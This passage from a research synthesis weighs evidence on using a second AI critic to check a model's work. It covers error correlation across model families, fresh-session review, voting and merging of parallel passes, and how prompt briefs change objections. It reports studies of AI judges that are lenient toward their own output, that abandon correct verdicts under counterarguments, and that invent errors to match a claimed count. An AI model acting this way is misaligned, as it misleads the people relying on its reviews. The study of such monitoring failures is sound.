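Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the human raters about how to apply a scale. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The Decider is also a poor example of a different kind of judge, because Perplexity built it by further training a language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data. The study is therefore good evidence that a new output format does not make errors independent, but weaker evidence about systems not derived from language models.

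### What a change of model family buys

The easiest second critic to add is the same model run again, and the usual alternatives are another model from the same developer or one from a different family. The largest drop in error correlation may come from switching to a different model, even one from the same family. In *Shared Item-Level Error*, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and at 0.59 between different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

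Three studies measured how much is gained by using models from different families. Kohli's nine judges included two from OpenAI and two from Meta. Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on an easier and a harder set of questions. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and used two kinds of simple classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The last column shows the result of the joint-miss formula with $m = 0.4$.

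| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Joint misses, within → across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 27% → 25% |
| Chen, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 29% → 27% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 26% → 25% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 | 25% → 22% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 | 26% → 24% |

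Choosing a second critic from a different model family therefore lowers the rate at which both critics miss an error by at most two or three percentage points. At a correlation of 0.39, cutting the second critic's own miss rate from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower it by between four and five. Gorbett and colleagues also counted joint failures directly. With the first classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the second, different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but knowing their families barely helps in choosing them. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all crossed families, and the most correlated was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

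Results are more favourable for critics that check a producer from another family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families check their own and one another's solutions. They measured the share of accepted solutions that were right, minus the share of all solutions that were right. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own work, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. The table covers a different case, in which two models judge the same material separately, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that how much a critic differs from the producer may matter more than how much the two critics differ from each other.

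The closest test to an actual second pass is a follow-up to the planted-error experiment described earlier. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same thirty pieces of work, all generated by Claude Opus 4.6, to reviewers from other developers. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two Claude reviews. Both reviewers in the mixed pair missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were unrelated, which gives a correlation (φ) of about 0.31.

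The 14-point gain may come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. Song's three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, while the GPT-5.4 review in the mixed pair found 64. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the advantage shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak outside reviewer, had a lower average F1 than Claude in a fresh session. On technical tutorials, every outside reviewer beat every Claude condition, but on code the fresh Claude session did best. A synthesis is more like a tutorial than like code, which is a modest reason to prefer an outside critic there.

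In one fact-checking study, using a model from a different family brought no measurable improvement. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models the same 300 claims and the same evidence. In one procedure, two roles proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor judged what each quotation showed. On claims that Qwen 3.5 27B had got wrong alone, the procedure's verdicts were wrong in 24 of 52 cases when Qwen was the auditor and 32 of 59 when Gemma 4 31B was. When each judged claims alone, Qwen 27B and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for Qwen's own 9B and 27B versions. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 42% of claims, compared with about 22% expected if their errors were unrelated. Much of this overlap was probably shared caution, since Qwen 27B answered "not enough information"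 on half the claims. In a critic, that habit would produce shared false alarms more than shared misses.

By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of the combined errors that both models made, even two unrelated judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by only about 18%. The reported figures are compatible with nearly independent errors, and they come from recent models on tasks much closer to a critic's work than multiple-choice questions are.

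Taken together, the evidence favours choosing the second critic by how many errors it finds on similar work, and using a change of family to decide between candidates of similar strength. (Mixed-model debate teams are a separate case, because their members also see one another's arguments.)

### Running code, checking sources and asking a person

A check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment can find errors that every model makes. Chen's models all failed the same 7.9% of programming tasks. Running the programs exposed those failures, and voting among the models' answers could not have fixed them. But a test only covers what its author thought to test, and tests written by the producer may reflect its misunderstanding of the task.

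A critic needs sources most when it checks facts. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with maths and logic puzzles than with factual recall, because a model that checks a fact from memory needs the same knowledge as the model that stated it. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of judges without sources is likely to miss the same false claims, and sends the panel's riskier approvals to be checked against evidence.

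How much a source check adds depends on which parts of it are done by code. In the procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, code confirmed that each quotation appeared in the cited passage, but a model decided what it meant. When they removed the relevant evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both proposers quoted a passage about "a prank website called React 365" from an unrelated story. The quotation was genuine, the 9B auditor accepted it as a refutation, and the system declared the claim refuted. For the tutoring synthesis, code could likewise confirm that a quoted effect size appears in the paper, but not that it refers to maths scores.

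Another mechanical check is to test whether the models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It cannot catch the rest, because in those cases both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

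People probably have more varied blind spots than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli estimated that a panel of people holds about twice as many independent votes as a panel of models, but the estimate treats the people as interchangeable, which tends to overstate their independence. Both human figures compare people with each other, so the correlation between a person's misses and a model's is a guess. If it were 0.2, a person who missed half the errors would leave 25% of all errors unfound after a critic with $m = 0.4$. A second model that missed 40% would leave the same share at Kohli's average correlation.

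## What the second pass sees and how many times it looks

Besides choosing a model, someone who orders a second pass on the tutoring synthesis has to decide what the critic will read: the whole conversation in which the producer wrote the synthesis, the synthesis alone, or the synthesis with the original request and the forty papers. They also have to decide how many reviews to run and whether later critics see earlier objections. The most direct evidence on what the critic should read and how reviews should be repeated comes from planted-error experiments by Song, who has since corrected some of the conclusions.

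### One review in a fresh session

Song calls the procedure cross-context review. First, in production, a user and a model write the work together in one session. In export, the user copies out the finished text without the instructions, drafts or reasoning. For the review, a new session receives only that text and a standard prompt. The critic checks whether the facts are right, whether the work contradicts itself, whether it would function in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything important is missing. It must give a location, a severity and a suggested fix for each objection. Finally, in integration, the user takes the objections back to the original session, or to a new one, and revises the work.

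The fresh session should help because it gives the critic no earlier decisions to defend and avoids presenting the work as the critic's own reply, the setting that produces self-attribution bias. The critic also has much less to read. Song puts a typical production conversation at more than 50,000 tokens and a review session at about 5,000.

The experiment used the thirty Korean-language pieces of work with planted errors described earlier: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece had one error for each question in the prompt. For example, a Korean business-day calculator treated only Sunday as the weekend, and a talk about the Model Context Protocol credited it to OpenAI instead of Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

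| Condition | What the critic had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | The production conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Reviewer shown the request | A new session with the original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The production conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

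The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but the test behind that claim used only the first of the three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and a different condition came first each time. Song also found that in one self-review run, 92% of the objections appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody can confirm that they came from the model.

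The corrected version excludes that run. Including it would make the fresh session's lead over a single self-review statistically significant (p = 0.043). Without it, that lead could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and the lead over the reviewer shown the request falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). Only the lead over a second self-review is still significant (p = 0.004). Song describes the remaining same-model records as unverified because they contain no raw model output.

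The surviving result, the low F1 of the second self-review, may come partly from the critic's instruction and not only from the shared session. According to Song's follow-up, the script for that review told the critic to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. The scores apparently cover only the second list, since it averages 5.5 objections per piece against 5.6 for a single self-review. A critic that followed the instruction would leave out errors it had already reported, and the scoring would count them as missed.

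A fairer comparison counts the errors that two reviews find between them. In the first run, two self-reviews together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews matched 64. But the fresh session did unusually well in that run, and other pairs of fresh reviews matched as few as 45. The data suggest, but don't establish, that a fresh session is better for the second pass.

The self-reviews were in Korean and the fresh reviews mostly in English, which also complicates the comparison. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh session. But the scoring program looked for words shared with a Korean answer key, so it may have missed correct objections in English. It could also credit an objection that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason.

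These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments, where the session had a large effect on ratings. But Song's prompt asked for a list of errors, and a self-review returned more objections per piece than a fresh session did. Leniency did not show up as a lack of objections here, perhaps because the prompt left little room to return none. The experiment also included no sound work, so the rating experiments are more relevant to a critic that has to pass or fail a synthesis, and they favour the fresh session. A fresh session adds little overhead, so it is a sensible default even if it helps only slightly in finding errors.

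### A second round of review

In another experiment with 150 planted errors, Song tested whether further rounds of review help. Claude Opus 4.6 again did the reviewing, and the rounds differed in what the critic had in front of it:

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| One pass in a fresh session | 0.376 |
| Second round with the critic's questions and the author's answers | 0.303 |
| Second round with the questions only | 0.293 |
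| Second round by a fresh critic with the work alone | 0.263 |

Extra rounds raised recall by about eight percentage points, but false objections rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece and precision fell from 0.30 to 0.20. Song later summarized the experiment as showing no improvement in recall, which conflicts with these figures. In a pilot on ten pieces, a third round lowered F1 further, from 0.270 to 0.216. The single-pass score is well above the 28.6% in the first experiment, probably in part because the scoring program had become better at matching Korean words, so scores can be compared only within each experiment.

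Song proposes two causes. One is pressure to find something new, which leads a critic to invent objections when it is asked to review again and has run out of real errors. The other is drift, in which a critic that has read the questions and answers starts criticising the conversation and neglects the work.

Song's change to the pilot prompt provides some direct evidence on drift. The pilot prompt asked the critic to verify the author's answers, which is close to asking it to review the conversation. The revised prompt said that the answers were for reference only and that the critic should look for new errors in the work. False objections fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece, so if drift matters, this instruction did little to stop it.

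The pressure explanation has a bigger problem. A single pass in the pilot found 48% of the planted errors, so more than two remained in the average piece when the second round began, although the critic may have been unable to find any more. More importantly, the lowest score came from the condition with a fresh critic, which knew nothing of the first review and so was under no pressure to add to it and had no earlier conversation to drift towards.

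Song takes this as confirmation that repetition itself causes the harm. But a fresh second critic is in the same position as the first, so apart from chance, its list should be just as good. The harm must come from how Song combined the two lists afterwards, which was by pooling them. The pooled lists averaged 18.4 objections per piece, compared with 9.3 for a single pass.

Pooling lowers the score partly because of the scoring method. According to the follow-up, the program credits each planted error at most once per review and counts every unmatched objection as false. If it treated the pooled list as one review and two critics had both noticed the weekend bug, it would count one objection as correct and the other as false.

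A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a list has $n$ objections and matches $t$ of the five planted errors. Precision is $t/n$, recall is $t/5$, and their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{n+5}$$

For a single pass, $n = 9.3$ and $F_1 = 0.376$ give $t \approx 2.7$. For the pooled list, $n = 18.4$ and $F_1 = 0.263$ give $t \approx 3.1$. If the second critic found as many errors as the first, the two lists together contained about 5.4 correct objections to about 3.1 different errors, so about 2.3 correct objections per piece were repeats.

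| How the lists are counted | Objections per piece | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9.3 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Two passes, repeats counted as false | 18.4 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Two passes, correct repeats merged | 16.1 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Two passes, false repeats merged at the same rate | 10.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Merging only the correct repeats recovers a little of the loss. If the two critics also repeated each other's false objections as often as their correct ones, merging those too would leave two passes slightly ahead of one. The real result is probably somewhere between, since two runs of one model share many of their mistakes but not all of them. These figures are rough because they treat averages as a single typical piece, and the published averages do not quite fit together (5.2 false objections at a precision of 0.30 would mean about 7.4 objections per piece, not 9.3). This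 condition also had only one run, while the others had three. Still, unmerged lists can explain much of the fall without any pressure on the critic.

Pressure may still explain the false objections in the rounds where the critic saw its own earlier questions. Anthropic's guidance for its coding agent, Claude Code, warns that a reviewer asked for gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound". But this tendency applies to a first review as much as a second, and a contrarian brief could make it worse in either.

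Some of the extra "false" objections may also have been real errors that nobody had planted. Later rounds would turn up proportionally more of these, because earlier rounds would already have listed the easiest planted errors. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and classed all of them as false. This is some evidence against the possibility, but the sample is small.

### Parallel passes need a filter

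Song recommends using any extra computation for parallel reviews, in which several critics work independently, rather than for sequential rounds. The evidence is that the highest F1 in the experiment, 0.393, came from running three single-pass reviews and accepting an objection only if two of them agreed.

But the worst condition was effectively parallel too. Its second critic started after the first but was not shown the first review, so running both at once would have changed nothing. Independent critics produced both the best and the worst scores, and the main difference was whether their lists were filtered. The results therefore support the advice only if the pipeline includes a vote or some other filter. Even then, the vote scored just 0.017 higher than a single pass and cost three times as much. It is also unclear how Song matched false objections across runs. An answer key makes it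 easy to tell that two correct objections concern the same error, but in ordinary use a person or another model has to compare the wording.

The choice of rule matters for whole pieces of work too. For the active critic from the earlier example, again with 30% of syntheses flawed, the rules would compare like this if the passes made unrelated mistakes:

| Rule for objecting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
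|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.70 | 0.20 | 14% | 60% |
| Either of two | 0.91 | 0.36 | 6% | 52% |
| Both of two | 0.49 | 0.04 | 19% | 84% |
| Two of three | 0.78 | 0.10 | 9% | 76% |

If an objection from either pass counts, silence is better evidence that the work is sound, but an objection is weaker evidence of a flaw. Requiring both passes to object has the opposite effect. A two-out-of-three vote does better than a single pass in every column, but only because the example assumes the passes make unrelated mistakes. Repeated runs of one model make closely related mistakes, which may be why Song's vote gained so little.

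A vote also discards any correct objection that only one critic raises. Merging the lists with a further model call avoids this. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested the approach on 1,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Half had needed changes, and the rest were clean. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each one up to ten times independently, and a further call combined the reports. Going from one report to ten raised F1 from 15.25% to 21.91% and recall from 13.9% to 30.4%. Those figures imply that precision stayed at about 17%. Merging therefore more than doubled the errors found without lowering the share of objections that were correct, which simple pooling failed to do in Song's experiment.

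Merging five reports also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 19.38% to 23.84%, with diminishing returns beyond five. This is better evidence for parallel passes than Song's vote, because the benchmark uses errors from real projects and includes clean work. However, both models date from 2025, and about five out of six objections still matched nothing the human developers had changed.

Another option is to check each objection before anyone sees it. In Anthropic's code review product, several agents examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step tests the candidates against how the code behaves, then the system removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, because engineers can ignore a bad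 finding without marking it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Many changes get no findings; the system reports them on 31% of changes under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000.

Giving each pass a different job may matter more than adding another pass of the same kind. Song's own paper is a small example. One fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, mostly wrong numbers and problems with sections. A later session that focused on the references found three missing references and wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 entries. An earlier critic had read the same list without questioning the names.

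Whether another pass is worth it depends on the cost of reading its objections. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for this from their work on OpenAI's code reviewer. If an objection is right with probability $q$, it is worth raising when

$$q\,S > V + (1-q)\,F$$

where $S$ is the cost that a correct objection saves, $V$ is the cost of checking it, and $F$ is the further damage from a false alarm. In the recalculation of Song's data, a second pass found about 0.4 new planted errors per piece. If only correct repeats are merged, someone has to read about seven more objections to get them, and about 6% are right. Even with $F$ at zero, an error would then have to cost more than 17 times as much as a check. If false repeats merge equally well, roughly a third of the new objections are right and the threshold falls to about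 three times. A good merging step may therefore do more for a second pass than a better critic would.

### What each choice of context hides

A fresh session removes the producer's explanations, but it also removes information that the critic may need. Suppose the client told the producer, halfway through their conversation, to leave out studies from before 2010, and the six missing papers with null results are all older than that. A critic with only the synthesis and the papers will wrongly object to the omission. Or suppose the client asked about primary schools and the synthesis mixes in results from teenagers. A critic that never sees the request can't notice that the synthesis answers a different question.

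Song found no benefit from showing the critic the request. In the follow-up, withholding it changed the F1 of GPT-5.4 from 32.3% to 32.1%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 26.8% to 29.0%, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.0% to 27.0%. Song did not test whether these differences were significant, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero. Even for missing material, Claude caught 13% of the errors with the request and 19% without it. But many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions, which a critic can spot in the work itself, so the results are weak evidence about requests full of specific constraints, where withholding the request should hurt most.

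Missing context also causes false objections. *SWR-Bench* examined 100 of them and attributed 48% to ignoring the surrounding code. In one case, the critic warned that an operation could crash if a variable had the wrong type, although the same change had just created that variable with the right type. Another 17% came from treating large modifications as risky without understanding what the developer intended, and 13% from not knowing the project's conventions.

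More context can also make reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on reviewing 100 pull requests, giving them either the changed lines and a short summary or the same material plus extracts from related code and tests. All eight scored lower with the extracts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's combined score for errors found and false objections fell from 0.190 to 0.122. Its score fell by more than half on problems that depend on surrounding code, where the extra context should have helped most.

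By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code. One likely reason for the difference is who selects the context. In Kumar's experiment, software chose the extracts in advance. Prompt length is unlikely to have been the problem, because the full prompt was only about 500 tokens longer. Kumar blames the models' difficulty in telling changed lines from unchanged ones, but did not test that separately. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reports that automatic retrieval often supplied irrelevant code, so the critic did little better than with the changed lines alone. It favours critics that look up what they need. However, letting a critic explore the codebase does not always help. In *SWR-Bench*, a critic that could do so averaged an F1 of 12.6%, against 12.5% for a simple prompt.

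Some teams run several critics that each lack something different. *Kleene*, a code review system described in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), starts three types of reviewer without the conversation history. One type works from the source code alone, another can consult external sources, and the last reads the project's rules, opening only those it judges relevant. For the tutoring synthesis, the main choices look like this:

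| The critic receives | What stays hidden | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole production conversation | Papers the producer never opened | Leniency, because the work appears as its own reply |
| The synthesis alone | The request, the papers and the client's later decisions | Misses omissions and a wrong scope |
| The synthesis and the request | The papers and the client's later decisions | Misses misreported studies |
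| The synthesis, the request and the papers | The client's later decisions | Objects to exclusions that the client asked for |

The remaining weakness in the last row is easy to fix by putting the client's decisions in a short list of requirements that leaves out the producer's arguments for the finished text. Anthropic similarly advises naming the work, the plan to check it against, and what counts as a finding.

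It is harder to decide whether the second critic should see the first critic's objections. If it doesn't, it will repeat some of them, but seeing them may bias it towards the first verdict. Song describes a pilot in which later critics could see earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. A pipeline can avoid both problems by having the second critic finish its list before it sees the first one, then dealing with repeats when the lists are merged.

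## Instructing or training a critic to object

The wording of a critic's brief can change its objections as much as its reading material can. For the second pass on the tutoring synthesis, four possible briefs are "review this", "find what is wrong", "argue that the conclusion is false", and "state the strongest opposing case, then say whether you believe it". No published experiment seems to compare all four, but tests of similar instructions suggest roughly what each would do:

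| Brief | Likely hit rate | Likely false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Review this" | Varies widely between models | Usually the lowest of the four |
| "Find what is wrong" | Somewhat higher | Higher, especially if the brief also asks for a fix or a set number of faults |
| "Argue that the conclusion is false" | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| "State the strongest opposing case, then say whether you believe it" | Unclear | Higher if the critic is persuaded by its own argument |

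### From "review this" to "find what is wrong"

"Review this" leaves the critic to decide what a review involves. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and asked models for a referee report in a single sentence. They then tried a 978-line prompt that spelled out how to check the mathematics, numbers, citations and general argument. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model found:

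| Model | Astrophysics, short → long prompt | Machine learning, short → long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |

The long prompt didn't simply make the models object more. On unaltered copies of the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections with the short prompt, 12 of them clearly false, and 69 with the long one, 9 of them clearly false. The false share rose from 9% to 13%, but a reader would have had fewer false objections to deal with. (These are shares of objections, not false-alarm rates.)

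Results improved partly because the detailed prompt made some critics do more checking. Claude Opus 4.7, working as an agent that could run code, wrote no scripts for the astrophysics papers with the short prompt and 21 with the detailed one, and the share of errors it found rose from 28.8% to 61.0%. The prompt may not need to be so long, since GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors with a concise version.

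The instruction "Find what is wrong" gives the critic no such list of checks, but it implies that something is wrong. That implication alone may have little effect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, each with three to seven language errors. Changing the prompt from "Does this text have errors?" to "This text has errors—find them" significantly raised the number of reported errors for only two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by about 0.6 per passage.

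Naming a number had a much larger effect. When the prompt claimed two more errors than a passage contained, the GPT and Claude models reported exactly the claimed number in 93–100% of their answers, while the two Gemini models never did. On one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when asked neutrally. When the prompt claimed six, it repeated that one and added five unsupported ones, including four complaints about spaces that weren't there. A low number can also suppress objections. On another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its list from eleven to two. A brief that asks for "the three main weaknesses" of the tutoring synthesis may therefore produce three, regardless of how many the synthesis has.

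Asking for an explanation and a fix can also make a critic harsher. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired correct programs with buggy versions and asked models whether each program met its written requirement. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. It rejected 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it had to explain and correct any program it rejected. The share of bugs it missed fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, with its rejections of correct programs rising from 26.2% to 36.0%.

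The prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so if the models kept to that order, reasoning in the explanation can't have caused the extra rejections. More likely, being asked for a fix biased the models toward finding something to fix. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) gives a similar account and reports that removing the fix step reduced the bias. One of its replacement prompts has the model list what the code must do before auditing it. For the tutoring synthesis, the critic could likewise list what the forty papers would need to show before judging whether they do.

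The way a prompt frames the work can also discourage a critic from objecting. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on finding signs of poor code design. Both almost stopped reporting defects when the prompt asserted that the code had already passed an automated check. A contrarian brief that mentions the first critic's approval may therefore discourage some of the objections it is meant to produce.

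### Asking for the case against

An instruction to argue that a conclusion is false requires an objection whatever the critic thinks, and models usually comply. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told seven models to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often, at 41.3%, but slightly less often on questions it could answer correctly than on those it could not. For every model, the refusal rates for those two groups of questions differed by less than seven percentage points. A model's willingness to argue against a conclusion is therefore very weak evidence about whether it thinks the conclusion is true.

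The argument can still be useful. If the critic names the six omitted tutoring papers, the reader can look them up, and they count as much as if a neutral critic had found them. But someone has to check the argument, because a critic given the same brief would also write a fluent case against a sound synthesis.

A critic told to argue against a piece of work can still approve it if it is then asked whether it believes its own case. *iMAD* (2025), a system for deciding when models should debate, uses a similarly structured prompt in which the model answers a question, must argue against its answer, and then gives a final answer with confidence scores for both positions.

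The risk is that the model's own objections lead it to abandon a correct verdict. Nikeghbal and colleagues gave seven models an argument for a wrong answer to questions the models had answered correctly, then had them answer again. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, or 30.4% when the prompt described the argument as its own earlier work. Averaged over the models, the rate was 20.9% in elementary mathematics but 59.2% in econometrics, which is closer to the subject of the tutoring synthesis.

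These figures probably overstate the danger for a current critic, because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. They also leave out a possible benefit, because the experiment didn't test whether a good argument would correct a wrong answer. The brief could still be worthwhile if the contrary case corrects as many wrong verdicts as it introduces.

A separate final judge might reduce the risk. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared how models respond to a rebuttal in conversation with how they judge the two answers side by side in one prompt. According to a summary by Nikeghbal and colleagues, models often deferred to the rebuttal even when they could pick the right answer side by side. The pipeline could therefore give the synthesis and the opposing case to a fresh session for the final verdict.

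The opposing case also needs limits. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns that a model asked for the strongest version of a weak plan may repair the plan without saying so and then approve the repaired version. It recommends asking for the strongest version that the text supports, with any repairs listed separately. A critic arguing against the tutoring synthesis could make a similar mistake by strengthening the opposing case with evidence that none of the forty papers contains.

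### Why more objections may carry no more information

Suppose a brief turns a share $g$ of the critic's silences into objections, regardless of whether the work is flawed. The new hit rate and false-alarm rate are

$$h' = h + g(1-h), \qquad f' = f + g(1-f)$$

Both rates rise, but the gap between them shrinks, because $h' - f' = (1-g)(h-f)$. The ratio that determines how much silence is worth stays the same:

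$$\frac{1-h'}{1-f'} = \frac{(1-g)(1-h)}{(1-g)(1-f)} = \frac{1-h}{1-f}$$

For the active critic from the earlier example, with 30% of syntheses flawed, the effect is as follows:

| Silences turned into objections | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 14% | 60% |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.60 | 14% | 38% |
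| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | never silent | 30% |

A study that reported only the hit rate would record an improvement from 0.70 to 0.85, although the critic had discovered nothing new.

A brief can also lower the critic's threshold, so that it reports suspicions it would otherwise withhold. Silence then becomes better evidence of sound work, because it means the critic didn't have even a weak suspicion. Jin and Chen's figures allow a rough test of which effect dominates. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false alarms rose from 26.2% to 73.2%, which corresponds to $g = 0.64$. Indiscriminate objections at that rate would have reduced its four missed bugs to one or two. It ended with none, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

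The result is different on MBPP, a larger set of programming problems. Asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's false alarms from 35.9% to 74.1%, which corresponds to $g = 0.60$. If the new objections had been random, GPT-4o should still have missed about eight of the 19 bugs it had missed before. It missed none, so some of the new objections must have followed real suspicions. But the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate fell from 60 points to 26, so the stricter prompt suits only a user who considers a missed bug much worse than a false alarm.

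Across all five models in the study, 48.2% of the explanations for rejecting correct code claimed a faulty algorithm, often without a testable counterexample. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the critic's proposed fix against tests, so that the fix can be used to check the objection.

### What happens when people are told to disagree

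Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation, or made the same arguments for high compensation at the experimenter's request. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

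The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for their original view. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that groups proposed. They compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates whose real opinion was unknown, matched the assigned position, or contradicted it. The sincere dissenters did better than all three kinds of advocate. Since even an advocate who believed the assigned position did worse, the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people find it hard to argue properly with someone who is only playing a role.

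Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people only an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk describe the earlier research the same way in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*. Schwenk's finding does not contradict Nemeth's results, because Schwenk compared the devil's advocate with unchallenged advice, while Nemeth compared it with a sincere opponent.

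More specific instructions may work better than a role. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting the reverse. People normally judge the study that supports their own view more favourably. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased did not reduce this bias. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A critic of the tutoring synthesis could apply the same test by asking whether the producer would have excluded the six papers if they had found a benefit.

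In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested whether people could improve numerical estimates by questioning their own first answers. About a hundred people estimated the dates of historical events twice. Before the second estimate, some were asked to assume that their first answer was wrong and consider why, while the others simply estimated again. Averaging each person's two estimates improved accuracy by about 4% among those who had questioned their first answer and hardly at all among the others. Averaging a person's estimate with someone else's improved accuracy more than either method.

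A contrary estimate can help even if it is less accurate than the original. Suppose its typical error (root mean square) is $r$ times as large as the first estimate's, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average has a smaller mean squared error than the first estimate when

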